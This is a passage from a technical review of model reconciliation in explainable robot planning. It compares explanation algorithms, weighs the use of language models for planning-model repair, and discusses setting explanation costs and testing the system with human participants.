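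| Differences between the models | Before 3 edits | Before 5 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 31 |
| 10 | 56 | 386 |
| 20 | 211 | 6,196 |

The Blocksworld times suggest roughly half a second per model. At that rate, with 20 differences, the search would take a couple of minutes to reach an explanation with three edits and more than 50 minutes to reach one with five, well over the limit in the 2026 tests.

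Vasileiou and colleagues had already compared their hitting-set method with the 2017 model-space search by Chakraborti and colleagues, which was partly guided because it tried edits to the plan's actions first. When they removed several preconditions and effects from every action in the observer's model, explanations had five to eight edits. The 2017 search solved none of the 12 problems within the 25-minute limit, while the hitting-set method took between 0.2 and 137 seconds.

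Explanation length alone doesn't account for this. When they removed all the preconditions and left the effects unchanged, explanations again had five to eight edits, but the older search solved all 12 problems in two to six minutes. The number of differences and the difficulty of each planning call evidently matter too. Hitting sets weren't always faster. On one Blocksworld problem with five edits, the hitting-set method took 125 seconds and the older search took 9.5.

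Blind search is the sensible first choice when there are only a few differences, since it needs only an ordinary planner. Stackelberg planning looks like the best replacement when explanations get longer, but the 2026 tests don't show how well it handles more differences, because every problem had five.

### Whether hitting sets solve the same problem

In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022), Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati argue that the hitting-set method solves a somewhat different problem. Their main objection is that its explanations add formulas to the observer's set but don't remove false ones. The algorithm does start by removing the observer's beliefs that contradict the robot's model, but some false beliefs remain.

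Suppose the observer wrongly believes that ringing a bell opens a gate to a shortcut. In the robot model, nothing opens the gate. The two sets of formulas don't contradict each other, because both allow for a robot that never rings the bell, so the clean-up doesn't remove the false belief. The 2022 paper concludes from a case like this that the observer will always see a shorter plan.

That conclusion goes too far, since the robot can add the formula that nothing opens the gate. This formula and the observer's belief that the bell opens the gate can both be true only if the bell never rings, which rules out the shorter plan. Adding all of the robot's formulas always works, because whatever they imply still follows when they are combined with the observer's. But the broader objection stands, because the observer still believes that the bell opens the gate and now has to conclude that ringing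 it is impossible. To really correct the observer, the robot would have to say that the bell doesn't open the gate.

The other objection is that Vasileiou and colleagues explain first why the plan works and then why no shorter plan exists, which can make the explanation longer. Suppose the observer thinks a door needs power and that the power is off. The robot could say that the door doesn't need power, or that its own first action switches the power on. Either statement explains why the plan works. But an observer who hears that the power is on may now expect the robot to take a lift, so the robot has to add that the lift also needs a key. A solver that chooses between the two statements before considering shorter plans may choose the one that needs this addition.

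The 2021 paper contains a partial answer to the first objection. Vasileiou and colleagues treat their smallest explanations as equivalent to MCEs and rely on the clean-up to deal with conflicting beliefs. Their planning tests only removed information from the observer's model, so they never included imaginary effects like the bell's. Neither did the 2026 comparison, because its models differed only in the initial state, where a false belief directly contradicts the robot's model. Vasileiou also helped to set up the hitting-set software for that comparison. The comparison is a reasonable test of the method's speed, but it provides little evidence about cases where the models differ on what actions do.

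### Language models and model repair

None of these solvers has a basis for choosing between explanations of the same length. Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, tested whether a language model could provide one. Their tasks were to change the initial state so that an unsolvable problem became solvable, or so that a given plan would work. They didn't test explanations of optimality. Several changes may work, but some are more reasonable. For example, if a wall and a chair both block a robot vacuum cleaner, moving the chair makes more sense.

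They used the language model in three ways: alone, to rank possible edits before a search, and to choose among the solutions a search found. The table gives the results for GPT-4, with the number of reasonable solutions in brackets.

| Role of the language model | Unsolvable problems fixed, of 564 | Given plans made to work, of 563 |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 399 (136) | 493 (264) |
| Ranks edits before the search | 270 (56) | 375 (278) |
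| Chooses among search results | 464 (81) | 258 (164) |

Caglar and colleagues concluded that the language model did better alone than in either combination, but their figures only partly support this. The last row of the table adds up their results for each domain; the totals they printed, 198 and 170, were much lower. On the domain figures, searching first fixed the most unsolvable problems, and ranking edits first gave slightly more reasonable solutions for the given plans. The language model alone still produced the most reasonable fixes for unsolvable problems, and a plan validator could have checked its answers with little computation.

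GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer language models are much better at a related task called model repair. In this task, nobody has the correct planning model. The solver receives a flawed one, usually with plans that should work and plans that should fail, and looks for changes that make each plan work or fail as it should. A 2025 survey by Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati covers the many versions of this problem. Most published methods take a finite list of plans. Sheng and Bercher replace the list with patterns written in temporal logic, which can describe infinitely many plans. Lutalo and Bercher, in *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, repair models that break large tasks into smaller ones and are missing some actions.

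*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) compares language models with a symbolic solver on 12 domains with deliberately introduced errors. The symbolic solver also uses hitting sets. It collects the changes that could fix each failed test, picks a smallest set that includes at least one change for each of those tests, and repeats until every test passes. It ignores the names of actions and facts, so it can't infer from the name "move" that an action should change the robot's location.

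Each repair was scored by how closely it matched the real corrections, using the F₁ measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed and unnecessary changes. The symbolic solver scored 0.49. The best language model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87, while the best of the models released in 2025 scored 0.53. The domains are public, so the models may have reproduced some of the answers from their training data.

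But GLM 5.2's repairs passed only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in one domain. Giving the models the test plans raised the best average to 92%. The symbolic solver passes every test by design. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher therefore recommend a hybrid, in which a language model ranks the plausible repairs and a symbolic solver guarantees that the result works.

Oswald, Oblinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, use a symbolic check in a different way. A language model writes a planning model from a description in ordinary language, and a search chooses which error messages to send back to the language model. With this feedback, GPT-5 mini produced a correct planning model at least once for every domain they tried. A designer could use such a system to draft the robot model.

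A hybrid should be easier to build for explanations than for repair. The robot can list the true edits by comparing the two models, so the language model only has to rank them. Caglar and colleagues set the cost of each edit higher than the combined cost of all the edits ranked above it. With those costs, a search would select the five top-ranked edits over a single edit ranked sixth, even though the explanation would be longer. To keep explanations short, a designer can instead give every edit a cost of 1 plus a small penalty for a low rank, with the sum of all the penalties below 1. The search then still returns a shortest explanation and uses the language model's ranking only to break ties.

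## Setting the weights and checking the result with people

Every solver described so far takes the cost of an edit as an input. Someone has to choose that cost, and it should reflect the burden the explanation places on both the robot and the person who hears it.

### What the price of an edit stands for

In MEGA's objective, the cost of an edit covers both sending and understanding it. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) also combines the costs of producing and processing a message into one figure, which can depend on the message's length, obscurity and complexity. Explanations also interrupt people, which adds a cost for each message, however many edits it contains.

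A designer can estimate all three in units of plan cost. For the tunnel, the road and the bridge, suppose plan cost is measured in minutes and a minute of the observer's time counts the same as a minute of travel. Each edit takes one minute to send over a poor radio link and two minutes to understand, and interrupting the observer adds two more minutes per message. The first edit therefore adds 5 minutes, and a second in the same message adds 3. The totals are 20 for the bridge, 17 for the road and 16 for the tunnel, so the robot takes the tunnel. It would have taken the road if every edit had added 5 minutes. MEGA can handle this kind of weighting without a new search because its saved results list the lowest-cost plan for each number of edits.

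Counting edits is only a rough measure of effort, because shorter explanations are not easier for everyone. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), people compared explanations of a meeting schedule. The shorter explanation was easier to understand for 64% of those who compared two reasons with three, and for 81% of those who compared two with four.

Explanations can also reduce effort. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people working on an optimization task reported less mental demand and effort when they had explanations. MEGA's objective adds a penalty for every edit the observer hears but doesn't subtract the effort they would otherwise have needed to understand the plan.

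### Giving edits different prices

The planner can also give each edit its own weight and add up the weights. In the three-route example, the road route needs only the correction about the bridge, while the tunnel route needs the corrections about both the bridge and the tunnel.

| Price of the bridge correction | Price of the tunnel correction | Road | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
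| 2 | 6 | **14** | 16 |
| 6 | 2 | 18 | **16** |

The two corrections cost a total of 8 in every row, but the choice still changes. Once the robot has corrected the observer about the bridge, the tunnel correction saves 4 units of travel, so it is worth making only if it costs less than 4.

In *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues estimated explanation costs from people's choices. They analysed answers from 100 people who compared pairs of explanations from a warehouse agent and picked the clearer one. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into a score for each option, and converted the scores into costs.

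| Kind of edit | Price |
|---|---|
| Add a fact | 0.87 |
| Change a fact's probability | 0.98 |
| Add a rule | 1.02 |
| Delete a rule | 1.15 |

These preferences are weak. Under the model, the chance that someone prefers the edit with the lower weight is the higher weight divided by the sum of the two, so people would prefer adding a fact to deleting a rule only 57% of the time. The weights are also relative, so a designer can't tell from them how many minutes of travel an edit is worth, and deleting a rule doesn't necessarily take a third more effort than adding a fact.

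Explanations of the same length can still differ in value to people. In *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) compared kinds of edits that earlier work had treated as equivalent. In their cargo-transport task, people preferred explanations about the effects of actions, which are more like rules than facts. Tang and colleagues' participants slightly preferred new facts to new rules. The two tasks were very different, so a designer shouldn't copy weights from one setting to another.

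The result still gives a planner a reason to choose one minimally complete explanation over another. Chakraborti and colleagues expect the same for balanced plans, since several can have the same score. Small differences in weight can break such ties, as they can when a language model ranks the edits. Designers can also ask users to compare examples. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, by Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, uses this approach to choose the step in a solution that is easiest to understand.

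### What people did with MEGA's plans

Chakraborti and colleagues tested their approach on 27 people who played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. Each participant saw 12 maps, knowing that the robot's map might be different, and judged whether the robot's plan was optimal. Participants earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points for asking for an explanation and none for skipping a map. The researchers also warned them that they would lose 400 points for approving a plan that couldn't work, though there were no such plans. Participants received $10 and a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their score.

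On half the maps, the robot followed its optimal plan. On the other half, participants could see a balanced plan or an explicable one. The average edits and plan costs given earlier for maps of a damaged building come from this study. We can derive the following extra costs and scores from them.

| Plan | Edits | Plan cost | Extra cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
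| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 3 | 1 + 3α |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | 10.5 | 10.5α |

These averages come from different sets of problems, so the weights calculated from them are only illustrative. If the averages described a single task, the robot would switch from the explicable plan to the balanced one at α = 1/7.5, or about 0.13, and to its optimal plan at α = 0.5.

The results on when people asked for explanations come from only two maps and 54 responses, 13 of them to explicable plans and 12 to balanced ones. Participants asked about balanced plans roughly as often as about optimal ones, in 75–80% of cases, as the theory predicts, because both kinds of plan look suboptimal until the robot explains them. A balanced plan shortens the explanation but doesn't stop people from wanting one. If interruptions are the main concern, the designer should add a penalty for giving any explanation at all, which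 makes explicable plans more attractive.

The sample is too small to show that the two rates are equal. If 9 of the 12 responses to balanced plans were requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%.

Participants also asked about explicable plans almost a third of the time, even though these plans were optimal on their own maps. The scoring probably encouraged this. For someone who expects an explanation to settle the matter, asking earns 45 points. Guessing earns 70p − 20 points on average, where p is their chance of being right without an explanation, so asking is worthwhile unless they are at least 93% sure. The possible loss of 400 points gives them more reason to ask. Even someone certain that the plan was optimal if it worked should ask if they thought the chance of it not working was more than 1 in 80.

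Conversely, participants failed to ask about 20–25% of the plans that should have looked suboptimal. Sreedharan and colleagues report about 40% in their fuller account of the study, possibly because they counted more maps. Both papers attribute these omissions to the limits of people's reasoning.

### Observers who don't plan optimally

A planner can allow for imperfect observers by accepting any plan whose cost in the edited mental model is within a margin δ of the best. In the three-route example, a margin of 3 has the same effect as the soft objective and allows the half-explained tunnel.

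*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* assigns a probability to each plan the observer might expect, with lower probabilities for plans that cost more. For example, if the probability falls by a factor of e for every 3 units of extra cost, an observer who thinks the bridge costs 6 and the road 12 would expect the bridge 88% of the time and the road 12%. A designer can fit that rate to people's predictions.

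Neither change helps people who doubt a plan that is optimal on their map. In the study, anyone who asked about an explicable plan received an empty explanation because there was nothing to correct. These people may have wanted confirmation that their map was right. Confirmation also takes time to communicate, but MEGA can't include it because it isn't an edit.

### One weight for different people

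Participants seemed to fall into two groups, one that asked for explanations much more readily than the other. With only 27 people, the split could be due to chance, but if it is real, it is a problem for any designer who sets α to suit the average person.

Suppose half the observers find edits easy, with a weight of 2 per edit, and the other half find them hard, with a weight of 10. In the three-route example, the tunnel is best for the first group, with a total of 12, and the bridge is best for the second, with a total of 20. The average weight of 6 selects the road, which is the best single choice for the whole population, with an average total of 18. However, the road's total is 2 higher than that of the best choice for each group. Setting the weight separately for each group lowers the average total to 16.

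*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) suggests sorting users into groups and working out a new user's group from their responses. This could take very few observations. Suppose one group asks for explanations of 90% of surprising plans and the other asks for explanations of 30%. If a new user is equally likely to belong to either group and asks for explanations of three surprising plans in a row, the odds become 27 to 1 that they belong to the first group.

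But a request for an explanation doesn't show why somebody asked. They may like explanations, or they may be worried about approving a bad plan. Preferences can also change with the task. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compared full explanations with contrastive ones, which give the reason an agent did one thing rather than another. People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others, and in another scenario their answers split into two groups. In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability Preferences*, Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) also found that some people strongly preferred the opposite of what the majority wanted. The majority's choice is a reasonable default, but users should be able to change it.

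### When the robot repeats a task

An observer who remembers an explanation needs to hear it only once, whereas a detour adds to the plan cost on every run. Over N runs, the total is

N × C(π, Mᴿ) + c × |E|

where c is the price of one edit. Repeating a task N times therefore has the same effect on the choice as dividing the price of an edit by N. The table shows the totals for the three routes if each edit costs 30.

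| Runs | Bridge, no edits | Road, one edit | Tunnel, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **20** | 42 | 68 |
| 5 | 100 | **90** | 100 |
| 10 | 200 | 150 | **140** |

The bridge is best for up to three runs, the road for four to seven, and the tunnel for eight or more. A planner that treats each run as a separate task would take the bridge every time.

The result depends heavily on how well the observer remembers the explanation. If each run after the first has a 20% chance of requiring the whole explanation again, the robot will give it 2.8 times on average over ten runs. The bridge is then best again, with a total of 200, compared with 204 for the road and 248 for the tunnel. Having a new observer on each shift has a similar effect.

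People may also get used to behaviour that nobody explains. In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) multiply the penalty for surprise by γ after each run. The total penalty over N runs is therefore (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) times the first run's penalty. With γ = 0.9, the total is about 6.5 times the first run's penalty after ten runs, and never exceeds 10 times that penalty.

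In one example, customers in a restaurant don't realize that a robot waiter can't pass between two tables. Putting up barriers would make its detour understandable. The planner chose not to add them for one visit but did for ten. In a separate delivery problem, some changes made the robot's behaviour less surprising but its plans longer. For 50 runs, the planner chose none of these changes, because the surprise would fade anyway while every run would still need the longer plan.

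Repeated surprises could instead make people trust the robot less. In *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021), the robot follows explicable plans until the supervisor trusts it, then switches to its own optimal plans. The study recruited 79 people to supervise a robot for ten rounds. In each round, they could either watch the robot or earn points on another task. The average total cost, including time spent watching, was 156 with this policy and 3,170 when the robot always followed explicable plans. Much of the gap must come from the maps, where most actions cost 1 but dealing with rubble could cost up to 245. The policy works partly because people stop watching, which is dangerous if the robot's own model is wrong.

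### Checks on the finished system

The first check, which needs no participants, is to run a separate program on every plan and explanation in a set of test tasks. The program should confirm that the plan works in the robot model, that each edit in the explanation is true and that the plan is optimal in the edited mental model.

The designer can then halve and double the weight on an edit. At a weight of 5 in the three-route example, the robot takes the road. Halving the weight switches it to the tunnel and doubling it switches it to the bridge, but the loss from a wrong weight is small in both cases. If the true weight is 2.5, taking the road is only 1.5 worse than taking the tunnel, and if it is 10, only 2 worse than taking the bridge. How much worse a wrong weight makes the result matters, as well as how often it changes the plan.

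Errors in the mental model can do more harm. The next table keeps the weight at 5 and assumes the plan cost of the stairs is too high for the robot to choose them. The robot takes the road and corrects the observer about the bridge, for an expected total of 17.

| What the observer really believes | How the road looks after the explanation | What the robot should have done |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot assumed | Best route | Road, one edit (17) |
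| The tunnel is open | Worse than the tunnel by 4 | Tunnel, one edit (13) |
| The bridge costs 20 | Best route, as it did before | Road, no explanation (12) |
| The road is blocked too | Impossible | Tunnel, two edits (18) |

If the robot takes the tunnel and gives both corrections, its plan looks optimal in all four cases. Sreedharan and colleagues use the term "conformant explanation" for an explanation that works for every mental model the observer might have. Here it brings the total to 18, only 1 more than the total for the robot's original choice. When the difference is larger, it may be better to ask the observer a question first.

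Before participants see the robot's plan, the designer should ask which plan they expect, to test the mental model directly. After the explanation, the designer can ask whether they know of a better plan and measure how long they took to decide. Including some people who receive no explanation and others who hear every correction helps show what the chosen weight achieves. The test should also include faulty plans. The MEGA study had no unworkable plans, so it couldn't show whether participants would have noticed one.
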